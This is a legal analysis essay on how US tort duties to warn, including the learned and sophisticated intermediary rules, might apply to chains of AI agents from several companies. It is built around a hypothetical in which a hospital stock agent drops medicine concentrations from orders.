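# Duties to Warn in Chains of AI Agents

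## What a duty to warn is, and who is in an agent chain

A duty to warn is a legal duty to tell people about a danger that one knows or should know about and that they are unlikely to recognise. In the United States it falls mainly under tort law, the part of civil law that lets injured people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Courts developed most of the duty's rules in cases about physical goods. A manufacturer sells to a distributor, which sells to an employer or a shop, and the injured person has often never dealt with the manufacturer.

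A similar problem arises with AI agents, which are software systems, built on AI models, that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. Two or more agents, often from different companies, form an agent chain when they pass tasks or results to one another. One company in the chain may know of a fault that matters to somebody several steps away. No court is known to have decided a duty-to-warn case about a chain of agents from several companies. Where the rules below are settled, they are settled for things like boats and building materials, so applying them to agents is argument by analogy.

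### The parties

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant agent to arrange lunch for thirty people, one of whom is allergic to peanuts. The assistant is an orchestrating agent, which means it splits up the task and chooses which other agents or tools do the parts. It reads the guest list from calendar software, sends the order to a catering firm's agent and pays through a payment service. The caterer's agent then orders a cake from a bakery's agent. A hand-off is any point at which one agent passes a task, result or message to another. The note about peanuts must be passed on at two hand-offs to reach the bakery's agent.

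Several companies are involved in this lunch. The model developer trained the AI model that the assistant runs on. The agent builder, called the "system provider" in some sources, combined that model with tools to make a working agent. The calendar and payment companies are tool providers because they supply software or services that an agent can call. The office manager's employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an agent in its own work or for its customers. The caterer and the bakery are also deployers, and their agents may run on other developers' models. One company can have more than one role, as when a model developer also builds and sells the agent.

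A party is downstream of another if it receives or relies on a product or output later in the chain. The bakery is downstream of the caterer, and the guest with the allergy is downstream of everyone else. An outside party is a person or organisation affected by an agent but without a contract with anyone in the chain, such as the owner of a website that the assistant overloads while searching for menus.

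### The hospital example

In a hypothetical case, a model developer finds in tests that its model drops the concentration of a medicine from an order in 1 of 400 hand-offs. The developer tells nobody, and nobody else knows of the fault. An agent builder uses the model in an agent that manages hospital stock, and a hospital deploys the agent. When the hospital's agent orders a medicine from a drug wholesaler's agent, the model drops the concentration. The wholesaler's agent fills the order with the wrong strength. A nurse gives the usual volume, and the patient receives an overdose.

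At a rate of 1 in 400, a hospital whose agent places fifty medicine orders a day would lose the medicine's concentration from an order about once every eight days.

### The basic duty

Lawyers usually state the duty in the words of a Restatement, a book of legal rules drawn from court decisions. The American Law Institute (2025), a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes Restatements mainly for courts. It aims to set out the law as it stands "or might appropriately be stated by a court", so the drafters have some room to improve on existing law. In a research guide, Brooklyn Law School classes Restatements as commentary, not primary law. They carry weight because judges respect them, but a section becomes law in a state only when the state's courts or legislature adopt it. Utah's Supreme Court, for instance, had long accepted one of the two sections relevant here when it adopted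 the other in 2021, "subject to interpretation in accordance with Utah's established law", as the American Law Institute noted in *The Institute in the Courts* (2022).

The older of the two is § 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965. It applies to anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable thing, for another person to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm if

1. it knew or had reason to know that the thing was likely to be dangerous in its intended use,
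2. it had no reason to believe that the users would realise the danger, and
3. it failed to take reasonable care to inform them.

Anyone the supplier should expect to use the thing can bring a claim, and so can anyone endangered by its probable use. The second group matters in the hospital because the patient never uses the stock agent.

Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) focuses on the product rather than the supplier's conduct. A product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and if leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe" (quoted in Steenson, 1998, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*). The missing warning may be one that either the seller or "a predecessor in the commercial chain of distribution" could have given.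 Read literally, that phrase covers an agent builder who sells an agent without a warning that only the model developer could have written.

So the duty falls on every seller in the chain, as the California Supreme Court's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016) confirms. In the Utah case *Feasel v. Tracker Marine* (2021), Chief Justice Durrant held for a unanimous court that the makers of a boat and its engine owe passengers a duty to warn. Craig Feasel was a passenger in a fishing boat that struck something in the water and threw him and the driver overboard. The driver was not wearing the lanyard that stops the engine when the driver falls out, so the empty boat ran on in a tight circle and the propeller struck Feasel at least three times. The court said that a user need not have bought the product, and may be someone "passively enjoying the benefit" of it, like a passenger in an aeroplane.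 Whether warning the boat's owner would have been enough depends on what was reasonable in the circumstances. A patient who benefits from a hospital's stock agent looks much like such a passenger, though no court has said so.

Both sections concern things that people supply, and whether AI software counts as a product is separately disputed. Abungu (2026) points out in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that a claimant can bring an ordinary negligence claim for personal injury whether or not a court treats an AI system as a product.

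### "Knows or should know"

Courts use slightly different phrases for the supplier's knowledge. Under § 388, a supplier has "reason to know" of a danger when it already has information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger. Durrant's phrase, "should know", also covers what a careful supplier would have found out. In California, the test is whether the risk was known, or knowable given the scientific and medical knowledge available. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and to a duty to test their own products.

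The model developer in the hospital example passes any of these tests for knowledge, since it measured the fault. The agent builder is harder to place because it did not know of the fault but could have tested for it. If each order carries an independent 1-in-400 chance of the fault, a builder who ran 100 test orders would have had a 78 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would have needed about 1,200 orders for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Expert witnesses would disagree about whether a careful builder of hospital software runs that many. The answer probably depends on what such a test costs, which may be very little for agents that trade test messages with one another.

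The wholesaler did not know of the fault in the model either, but it had an order in its systems that gave no concentration. That knowledge may have been enough to give it a reason to ask.

Abungu expects developers to argue that a particular accident was unforeseeable because its causal path was new or obscure. Abungu proposes that courts deciding whether a duty exists should ask only whether the broad category of harm was foreseeable. In the example, the builder could argue that the causal path was new or obscure, but the developer could hardly do so because it had recorded that path.

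The developer's own testing exposes it to liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the prospect of liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks, and concludes that tort law needs government regulation alongside it. The "should know" standard partly addresses this problem, because deliberate ignorance is no defence. But an injured patient has a much stronger case with the developer's own test report than if they must prove which tests the developer should have run.

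### What makes a warning adequate

Under the test Utah's courts use, a warning must be likely to catch the user's attention, be comprehensible, and give a fair indication of the specific risks. In *Feasel*, Durrant revised the last part of the test, so that a warning's intensity and level of specificity must now also be "justified by the magnitude of the risk".

The boat case shows why specificity matters. The boatmaker's manual included instructions to test and use the lanyard, and a placard near the throttle listed it as something to check before starting. The engine maker's manual warned that the boat could strike a driver who fell out. The court of appeals had nonetheless ruled against the companies, because none of the warnings mentioned that failing to wear the lanyard could lead to the boat circling. The driver said he knew the boat could spin in bad weather, but not that it could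 spin in calm weather, as it did. The engine maker's product safety manager testified that an explicit warning would probably get more drivers to wear the lanyard. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warnings were adequate, and sent the case back for the trial court to apply the revised test.

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" warns of the missing concentration roughly as well as the placard warned of the circling boat. It is true and concerns the right equipment, but it gives a hospital no reason to do anything in particular. The developer might reply that everybody knows models make errors, and suppliers need not warn of obvious or generally known dangers. That reply seems weak to the extent that the danger is specific. A hospital that learned that the model sometimes drops concentrations from orders could make a small change to its system so that it rejects any order without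 one.

Specific warnings have a drawback too, because a model may have hundreds of known faults, and Durrant acknowledged that warnings lose their force as they become too broad or inclusive. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) similarly argues that when developers send deployers too many warnings, people who must constantly dismiss them become less attentive to the important ones. Tying specificity to the size of the risk is one way to choose which faults to warn about. A fault that can cause an overdose should be near the top of the list for a hospital, but would not be on the list for the office lunch.

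### Negligence and strict liability

Claimants in warning cases commonly sue for negligence or under strict liability. To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonably prudent person or company would have. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so if a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer is liable however good its inspections were.

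Negligence and strict liability nearly merge when the defect is a missing warning. A company cannot warn of something that nobody could have known, so most courts make even strict liability depend on knowledge. The Utah Supreme Court held in *House v. Armour of America* (1996) that a manufacturer is strictly liable for an absent or inadequate warning where it "knows or should know" of the risk, which is close to the definition of negligence. Section 2 of the Third Restatement avoids both labels. Steenson reviewed the Minnesota decisions and concluded that the strict liability warning cases there "really are negligence cases". A few years later, Richard Cupp and Danielle Polage noted in the *New York University Law Review* that commentators had begun to wonder whether a claimant's choice between the two is largely rhetorical.

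The distinction between negligence and strict liability has some practical effect. In California, a seller can defeat a negligence claim by showing that a prudent seller could reasonably have decided not to warn. Under strict liability, the reasonableness of that decision doesn't matter, and the seller is liable if a warning was feasible and its absence caused the injury. Suppose the model developer discussed the 1-in-400 figure and decided, in good faith, that any hospital would check its medicine orders anyway. A jury might find that decision reasonable, in which case the developer would not be liable for negligence but could still be strictly liable.

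The labels can also matter for companies later in the chain. Because § 2(c) covers warnings that a predecessor could have given, a seller who took every care may still be liable for someone else's failure to warn. Some legislatures have limited this liability. Under the Minnesota statute that Steenson describes, a seller other than the manufacturer could generally leave a strict liability case once the claimant had sued the manufacturer, but not if the seller had exercised significant control over the design. A company that only resells a finished agent might be able to leave a case this way, but an agent builder probably would not, because it chooses the tools and writes the instructions.

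### When the loss is only financial

The patient's claim is for a bodily injury. Suppose instead that a pharmacist notices the wrong strength before anyone uses the delivery, and the hospital throws it away, pays for an urgent replacement and postpones two operations. The developer still gave no warning, but the hospital has lost only money, so the economic loss rule probably bars it from suing the developer in tort.

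The rule keeps purely financial losses out of product liability law. Under § 21 of the Third Restatement, as Steenson sets it out, a claimant can recover financial loss if it results from harm to the claimant's person, harm to another person in whom the claimant has a legally protected interest, or damage to the claimant's property other than the defective product itself. The drafters excluded other financial losses because losses from a product that performs badly belong to contract law, where buyers and sellers can bargain over them, and because tort law has traditionally excluded some financial losses even when the claimant has no contract to sue on.

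The line tort law draws between recoverable and unrecoverable financial losses can produce odd results. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a dentist's anaesthetic machine arrived with the oxygen and nitrous oxide labels reversed. A patient died, the press reported it, and the dentist's practice shrank. The dentist can recover the lost income because it resulted from harm to a person. By the same reasoning, the hospital might recover for business lost after an actual overdose but recover nothing in tort for the overdose its pharmacist prevented. Minnesota's Supreme Court avoided that sort of result for asbestos in 1992, when it let a building owner claim the cost of removing asbestos fireproofing, reasoning that owners should not have to wait until somebody falls ill. Steenson regards the asbestos cases as unique.

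The rule matters a great deal for agents because much of their work is moving money and data. A chain that pays the wrong supplier or corrupts a customer database will often cause no injury or physical damage. Minnesota's statute referred to damage to "tangible property", and corrupted records would probably not qualify. Companies with a contract can rely on its terms, but a company further along the chain may have no contract. In 1997, the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed a $50 million jury award to four related photography companies over failed film-processing materials from 3M. Two of the companies had never bought or used the materials, and the court held that a seller is not liable to such a company for lost profits alone, even for breach of warranty.

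The best-known way around the rule is a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which can cover financial loss when someone in business carelessly supplies false information for others to rely on. Such a claim fits silence about a fault less well than it fits a false statement. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts widen the duty of care in negligence to cover economic injury when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. The wider duty would help the victim of an agent that commits something like fraud, but it probably wouldn't cover an agent that drops a number from an order, because that looks more like a clerical slip.

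### The questions the overdose raises

In the hospital example a general duty to warn is easy enough to state. Applying it means answering several questions separately.

- **Who had to be told?** The candidates are the builder, the hospital, the wholesaler and the patient. Herbosch argues that a warning about an AI agent should go to the person using it and to those who oversee its deployment, and not to the person whom it harms. The patient could have done nothing with the information. The wholesaler could have, and it neither used the faulty model nor had any dealings with its developer.
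- **Who had to tell them?** Only the developer knew of the fault, but it may not have known that a hospital was using its model. The builder knew about the hospital and not about the fault.
- **In what form?** A sentence in the model's technical documentation might reach the builder's engineers. It would not reach the hospital's pharmacist, or the wholesaler's agent at the moment when an order arrived with a gap in it.
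- **Was telling one party enough?** If the developer had warned the builder, and the builder had passed nothing on, the patient would have received the same overdose.

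## Prescription drugs: when warning the doctor is enough

Prescription drugs are the clearest case in which warning one party is enough. Under the learned intermediary rule, a US maker of prescription drugs or devices generally meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. The rule is settled law for these products in almost every state. How far it could extend to an AI agent depends on the reasons courts have given for relying on doctors.

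### How the rule arose

Maxine Cornish took Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, every day for about four years from November 1958. The drug permanently damaged her eyesight. It had this effect on a small percentage of patients, and nobody could predict which ones. In *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish* (1966), a federal appeals court upheld an $80,000 judgment against the manufacturer for failing to warn her doctors.

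The company argued that it had no duty to warn of a danger that affected only a few unusually sensitive people. Some courts had accepted that argument for goods sold in shops, partly because a label is useless to buyers who do not know they are sensitive. The appeals court replied that a patient's doctor is a "learned intermediary" between the patient and the manufacturer. A doctor who knows the symptoms can watch for them, especially when the injury develops slowly. So the phrase began as a reason for holding a company liable. A New York court had already stated the rule itself in *Marcus v. Specific Pharmaceuticals*, as the law firm Reed Smith (1998) points out, but later courts usually credit *Sterling*.

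In 1960 the company added retinal damage to Aralen's "product card", which its salesmen gave to doctors. But there was evidence that doctors seldom looked at these cards and could easily miss a change. The company didn't write to every doctor until January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. It also blamed her doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature, but the court said their failings were no excuse if the company had not made reasonable efforts to warn them. Like the change to the product card, a new line in an AI model's release notes may be easy to miss.

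Later courts explained more fully why a manufacturer may rely on a doctor. In 1978, Washington's Supreme Court described a doctor who studies the product, knows the patient, exercises independent judgment and decides what to tell the patient (quoted by Owens in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, 2017). In 1991, the Arkansas Supreme Court added that a manufacturer often cannot reach each patient and that direct warnings would interfere with the relationship between patient and doctor (quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce).

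The rule therefore has four main premises: the doctor has expertise, knows the patient, makes an independent choice and can pass the warning on. When they hold, a manufacturer that has adequately warned the doctor is not liable if the doctor fails to tell the patient. The patient's claim is then against the doctor, as Groban (2024) explained in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC*. The patient can still sue a manufacturer that fails to warn the doctor.

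### When nobody weighs the risk for the patient

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old man, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic.

Six months earlier, the US Surgeon General had reported that the vaccine appeared to cause less than one case of polio per million doses, mainly in adults. The manufacturer, Wyeth, printed extracts from the report on a leaflet in each 100-dose bottle. Its salesman also told the medical society, which had bought the vaccine, about the risk. Nobody told the pharmacist, who did not read the leaflet, and the advertising posters did not mention the risk.

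Wyeth argued that telling the medical society was enough. Judge Merrill, writing for the majority of a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968). The vaccine was officially a prescription drug, but no doctor had weighed its risks for each person at the clinic. Davis had a real choice, because an adult's risk of catching polio naturally that year was about one in a million, roughly the same as the risk from the vaccine. Wyeth therefore had to warn the people taking the vaccine or oblige the medical society to warn them.

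Wyeth knew that nobody was passing the warning on, because its salesman had managed the campaign for the medical society, and this knowledge counted against it. The dissenting judge thought the leaflet and the salesman's disclosure were enough to defeat the claim that Wyeth had failed to warn as a matter of law.

Thirty years later, the Third Restatement included a general test along these lines, which O'Hern (1999) quoted in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc*. Under § 6(d), the manufacturer must warn the doctors and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position.

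### Contraceptives and advertising

Massachusetts made an exception for contraceptive pills, even though doctors prescribe them. Carole MacDonald had taken the pill for about three years when she had a stroke in 1976, at about twenty-nine, and lost roughly a fifth of her brain tissue. The packaging warned of abnormal blood clotting that could be fatal, and a booklet mentioned the brain, but neither used the word "stroke". MacDonald testified that she would not have taken the pills if she had known of that risk.

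In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), the jury found that a contraceptive manufacturer had adequately warned a woman's doctor but not the woman herself. Under the ordinary rule, warning the doctor would have been enough, and the manufacturer would have won. Justice Abrams instead reinstated the verdict in the woman's favour. Abrams reasoned that a healthy woman choosing a contraceptive takes an active part in the decision, while the doctor's part is relatively passive. The doctor may see her only once a year, and she cannot remember everything from that conversation. The manufacturer could easily give her written information, since federal rules already required it to.

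Justice O'Connor dissented, pointing out that nearly every other court had applied the ordinary rule to contraceptives. O'Connor wrote that a doctor must exercise professional judgment before prescribing any drug, even when the patient asks for it. In deciding what a manufacturer may count on, O'Connor looked to the doctor's professional duty, while Abrams looked to how the pill was actually prescribed and used.

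New Jersey's Supreme Court added an exception for advertising to patients in *Perez*. Wyeth had advertised Norplant, a contraceptive implant, on television and in women's magazines. The women who sued said none of the advertisements mentioned that removing the implant could cause pain and permanent scarring. Justice O'Hern wrote that the law relied on "images of health care that no longer exist", in which companies advertised only to doctors. He concluded that a company that promotes a drug's benefits directly to patients should not automatically escape the duty to warn them of its dangers.

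Few courts have followed New Jersey in making an exception for advertised drugs. The Texas Supreme Court unanimously rejected the exception in *Centocor v. Hamilton*, as Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham (2012) reported in *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine*. The patient's case was weak because she had seen her doctor and decided to take the drug before she watched the company's video. According to The Texas Lawbook, the court left room for exceptions in other cases. The court also noted that most judges outside West Virginia had declined to follow New Jersey, according to American Medical News (2012). West Virginia's highest court had gone further than New Jersey in 2007, when Chief Justice Davis declined to adopt the learned intermediary rule at all. The state's legislature adopted the rule in 2016.

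Advertising alone therefore seems a weak basis for an exception. An agent builder that tells hospital patients how safe its product is might owe them a warning in New Jersey, but probably not in Texas.

### The hospital that bought the robot

A doctor's knowledge may also not protect a manufacturer when someone else must make a separate safety decision. In 2008 a Washington surgeon removed Fred Taylor's prostate with the da Vinci System, a surgical robot. It was the surgeon's first unsupervised operation with the robot. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, had advised surgeons to avoid patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, or with previous lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had already had three lower abdominal operations. The surgery tore his rectal wall and left him with lasting injuries, and he died about four years later.

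A jury cleared Intuitive, which makes a surgical robot, because the company had warned the surgeon. Washington's Supreme Court set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial. Justice Owens held that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The hospital let surgeons operate alone after two supervised procedures, while two other hospitals in the state required three and four. Experts testified that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures. The hospital might have set a stricter requirement if it had known more about the danger, and nobody expects a surgeon to pass a manufacturer's warnings on to the hospital.

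Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning, but argued in dissent that Taylor's widow could not sue for breach of a duty owed to somebody else. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the state's law. The decision rests on a Washington statute that requires adequate warnings "with the product", so it does not bind courts elsewhere.

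Its reasoning fits the hospital example rather well. A pharmacist may decide whether to approve an individual medicine order, but the hospital decides whether to use the agent and what checks to place on it. If the developer warned only the pharmacist, the people who could make the system reject orders that don't state a concentration might never hear of the fault.

### Would a warning have changed anything?

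An injured person who proves that a company should have warned an intermediary must also prove that the missing warning caused the injury. That means working out what the intermediary would have done if warned.

Michelle Himes sued Somatics, which makes a machine for electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression. She said the treatment had caused permanent memory loss and brain damage, and that Somatics had not warned her doctor of those risks. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway, so a federal trial court ruled for Somatics. The appeals court asked California's Supreme Court whether a patient had to show that the warning would have changed the doctor's decision.

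In a unanimous opinion, Justice Groban answered that she did not. A patient can instead prove that

1. the doctor would have passed the stronger warning on, and
2. a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment, even though the doctor still recommended it.

The second step depends on the patient's circumstances, including how ill she was and whether other treatments had failed, and not on what she now says she would have done, which hindsight can distort. Himes had already tried at least nine drugs. Groban acknowledged that a prudent patient would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that a doctor thought necessary to save her life, but left that question to the federal courts.

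Boranian (2024), on a blog about drug and device litigation, objected that the decision makes causation easier to prove and will lead to speculation. The objection has some force, because the court must imagine a conversation and a decision that never happened. But a test limited to the doctor would make the patient's consent irrelevant, and Groban thought that was inconsistent with the rule's purpose of helping patients make informed choices.

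In the hospital example, the patient had no choice about the stock agent, so the second step would have to change. The patient's lawyer would need to show that the builder would have passed on the developer's warning, and that the hospital would then have added a check. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the builder would have passed the warning on, and a 70 per cent chance that the hospital, if warned, would have added the check. The chance of both is 49 per cent, just under the usual standard of "more likely than not". Jurors do not normally multiply probabilities like this, but each extra company gives the developer's lawyer another chance to argue that the warning would have stopped there.

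An intermediary might also never read the warnings. Somatics claimed that Himes's doctor had not read any of the material it sent him, so a stronger warning would have made no difference. Groban did not decide whether that would defeat a claim. A developer could say the same of a builder whose engineers ignore its safety notices. The case might then depend on the builder's records of which notices the engineers opened.

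For an agent, there may be better evidence than anyone's recollection. Engineers can't rerun a doctor's appointment, but they could rerun an agent's order many times, with and without the warning, and count how often the agent acts on the order. The test would be less useful if the developer had changed the model since the accident, or if nobody had kept the original inputs.

### The pharmacist who approves orders

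Suppose that the hospital requires a pharmacist to approve every order its agent prepares. Could the developer discharge its duty by warning the pharmacist?

The pharmacist has expertise in medicines, and courts have not limited the rule to doctors. In *Perez*, the lower appeals court treated a nurse who could legally prescribe and insert Norplant in the same way as a physician. The pharmacist in West Yellowstone did not protect Wyeth, but the court objected that nobody weighed the risks for each person, not that a pharmacist could never do so.

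The pharmacist in the hospital example is ordering stock and probably doesn't know which patients will receive it. That matters less here than it would with side effects, which a doctor has to weigh for each patient because the same drug may help one person and harm another. An order with its concentration missing benefits no patient, so the developer has less reason to leave the decision to a pharmacist and more reason to warn whoever can prevent the error.

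The premise of independent judgment is harder to satisfy. Suppose the pharmacist approves 300 of the agent's outputs a day, spending twenty seconds on each, or an hour and forty minutes in total. Fifty of those outputs are medicine orders. If the fault affects one medicine order in 400, it appears about once in 2,400 approvals. A pharmacist who doesn't know what to look for could easily miss it.

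The developer's lawyers would rely on the 1978 passage, under which a manufacturer may reasonably assume that a properly warned professional will use informed judgment. They could add O'Connor's point that the duty to exercise judgment applies to every prescription, however routine. The patient's lawyers would answer that the pharmacist's role had become at least as passive as the doctor's in *MacDonald*, and that a signature on each order would not prove that anyone had considered it.

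Whether a supplier can rely on the pharmacist should probably depend on what the supplier knows about how orders are approved. Suppose an agent builder designed the approval screen, included a button that approves fifty orders at once, and collected data showing that the pharmacist usually presses it within seconds. That builder is in much the same position as Wyeth, whose salesman knew how the clinics worked. A model developer that has never seen the screen has a better argument for relying on the pharmacist, if its warning mentioned the missing concentrations.

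Even a good warning could fail if the pharmacist approves the order too early. The model drops the concentration when it hands the order to the wholesaler's agent. A draft approved before then may still include the concentration, so the pharmacist could check it carefully and find nothing wrong. Under the test in § 6(d), this pharmacist is not in a position to reduce the risk. To be useful, the approval would have to cover the message the wholesaler receives.

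### Can the hospital's agent be "learned"?

The developer might instead send the warning to the hospital's agent in machine-readable form. The agent may have access to more pharmacology than any one pharmacist, and its attention does not lapse after 2,399 orders. Software could qualify as a learned intermediary if "learned" only meant well informed.

The legal test requires more. Section 6(d) refers to health-care providers, and the New Jersey court that accepted a nurse relied on her legal authority to prescribe. A stock agent has no licence and no professional duty to patients, and an injured patient cannot sue it. When a doctor withholds a warning, the rule protects the manufacturer, but the patient can still sue the doctor. If a warning to software had the same effect, the developer could escape liability, and the patient would have to find another company to sue. The hospital is the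 obvious candidate, but it is a separate question whether the law treats the hospital as knowing what its agent received.

The agent's independence is also doubtful, because it runs on the faulty model, whereas a doctor warned about Aralen is separate from the drug. Warning the agent about dropped concentrations means relying on the model to correct its own mistake. That might work if the warning prompts the agent to check each message before sending it, but it might also fail in 1 of 400 hand-offs, as before. An agent running on a different model would be a better intermediary. A simple program that rejects any order without a concentration would be better still, because it would do what the warning was meant to do, even though it lacks a doctor's expertise.

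For these reasons a court would probably not treat the agent as a learned intermediary. Sending the agent a message could still be a sensible way to warn the hospital, but the developer would have to show that the message reached somebody who could act on it, or that the agent itself reliably did so.

### Medical AI with and without a doctor

The rule fits some medical AI, such as software that suggests a dose to a doctor, better than it fits a stock agent. The doctor knows the patient and can reject the suggestion. The software's developer can point out that the rule already covers many medical devices, including the machine in *Himes*, and that a patient could do little with a table of error rates. Herbosch thinks warnings about AI agents should go to the people who use and oversee them, which here would also mean the doctor.

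However, a doctor's expertise in medicine may not extend to how software fails. Cornish's doctors would have recognised retinal damage if they had known to look for it, but a wrong dose from a model can look exactly like a right one. The developer may be the only party that knows which patients or wordings produce errors, so a general reminder to use clinical judgment does little to help the doctor spot them. This objection is much weaker if the developer discloses the specific fault, so it is a stronger argument for better warnings to doctors than for warning patients instead.

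Warning the doctor is probably not enough when no professional stands between the supplier and the patient. Suppose a patient uses an agent at home to manage medicines, and the agent changes a dose without a doctor or pharmacist reviewing it. That patient resembles the people at the West Yellowstone clinic, or somebody buying medicine in a shop. By analogy with *Davis*, the supplier would have to make sure that the patient received the warning, either by giving it directly or by obliging another company in the chain to give it. A contract clause requiring that company to pass warnings on would help, but it would not protect a supplier that knew the company was ignoring it.

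If the hospital lets the stock agent order without approval, the patient has no professional checking the agent's messages either. But the useful warning is still the one to the hospital. The hospital bought the agent much as a factory buys materials, rather than prescribing it for a patient, and a broader rule governs when suppliers may rely on such commercial buyers.

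## Asbestos pipe: when a supplier may rely on its buyer to warn

The sophisticated intermediary rule lets a supplier rely on an informed buyer to warn later users, if that reliance is real and reasonable. The buyer does not have to be a doctor or hold a licence, so the rule could apply to a company that buys an AI model. The California Supreme Court formally adopted the rule in *Webb*, an asbestos case. California's standard jury instructions, listed in Justia's *Series 1200*, now include one called "Reliance on Knowledgeable Intermediary".

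Some courts, including those of Florida and Texas, have called this rule the "learned intermediary" doctrine, and Massachusetts's highest court called it the "bulk supplier" defence. A decision about a "learned intermediary" may therefore not involve doctors.

### From the mine to the warehouse

William Webb was a warehouseman and truck driver for Pyramid Pipe & Supply. Between 1969 and 1979 he handled an asbestos cement pipe called Transite, which left a dusty residue and had no warning label. Nobody told him that the dust could cause cancer or that he should wear a respirator. In January 2011 he learned that he had mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by inhaling asbestos fibres.

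Some of the asbestos came from a South African mining company, which produced crocidolite, the most toxic form. A broker, Special Electric, arranged the sales to Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products. The mining company shipped the asbestos straight to Johns-Manville's plants, so Special Electric earned a commission without taking possession of it. Johns-Manville made the pipe in Long Beach, California, and sold it to a distributor, Familian Pipe & Supply, which sold it to Pyramid.

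Crocidolite got into the pipe because Johns-Manville recycled broken pieces of its other products, and this scrap could make up a fifth of the components. Crocidolite was not in the formula, so anyone who checked the formula would have missed it. An agent chain can acquire a hidden component in much the same way if a tool the agent builder chose starts sending some of its work to another company's model.

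Webb and his wife sued, and the jury assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18 per cent to Special Electric and 33 per cent to others. La Fetra (2016), who had filed a brief supporting Special Electric, reports in *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* that the award against the company was $900,000. Special Electric argued that it did not have to warn a buyer as expert as Johns-Manville. The trial judge ruled in its favour despite the verdict, but the Supreme Court disagreed and the verdict stood.

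### The two-part test

Justice Corrigan, writing for the majority, held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn later users if

1. it adequately warned its immediate buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger, and
2. it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people who would encounter the product later.

The rule is a defence, so the supplier must prove both parts. A model developer would have to show that its trust in an agent builder was justified, without the injured patient having to prove otherwise.

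Special Electric had trouble meeting the first part. Johns-Manville required a warning label on bags of asbestos, but the general supervisor of the Long Beach plant recalled that the crocidolite bags had none until the early 1980s. Johns-Manville knew a great deal about asbestos. It had been aware of health hazards since the 1930s and had its own research department and a mine in Quebec. But there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than ordinary asbestos, and at least one Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer.

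On the second part, Special Electric had not tried to show that it relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. Corrigan accepted that direct proof may be hard to find decades later, and said a jury could infer reliance from the companies' dealings. Nothing in the trial record supported that inference. The jury could also have found any reliance unreasonable, because a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

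A developer that did not think about hospitals until a patient sued would have trouble proving that it had actually relied on the builder to warn them. A contract clause requiring builders to pass on safety notices would be some evidence of reliance. A message from the builder confirming that it had told its hospitals would be better evidence.

*Webb* leaves open whether a company that only brings buyers and sellers together is part of the chain of distribution for strict liability. Special Electric argued that such a broker is not, but the Supreme Court did not consider the argument because the lower courts had not addressed it. A company that runs an online marketplace for other companies' AI agents could make the same argument.

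### What the buyer already knows

The first part of the test draws on a related rule, the sophisticated user defence, which the California Supreme Court adopted in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). Johnson was an air-conditioning technician who heated pipes containing leftover refrigerant. At high temperatures the refrigerant can turn into phosgene, a poisonous gas, and Johnson said that breathing it had scarred his lungs. He held the highest federal certification for his trade. From 1997 he received a safety data sheet every time he bought the refrigerant, though he testified that he had not understood from it that he should avoid heating the chemical.

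Technicians had generally known of the danger since as early as 1931, and the court held that the equipment manufacturer did not have to warn Johnson about it. The test is what trained members of the trade should know, because a manufacturer cannot find out what each technician has forgotten or misread.

Unlike Johnson, Webb was not someone who should have known of the danger himself, so Johns-Manville's expertise could protect him only if the company warned him or made the pipe safer. A supplier that relies on an expert buyer must therefore also satisfy the second part of the test.

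All the justices adopted the sophisticated intermediary rule, but they split 5–2 on how to apply it, according to Appellate Strategist's *California adopts sophisticated intermediary doctrine* (2016). Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, joined by Justice Chin, agreed that Special Electric should lose but objected to the words "should have been aware". In her view, a supplier should either warn its buyer or actually know that the buyer knows of the danger.

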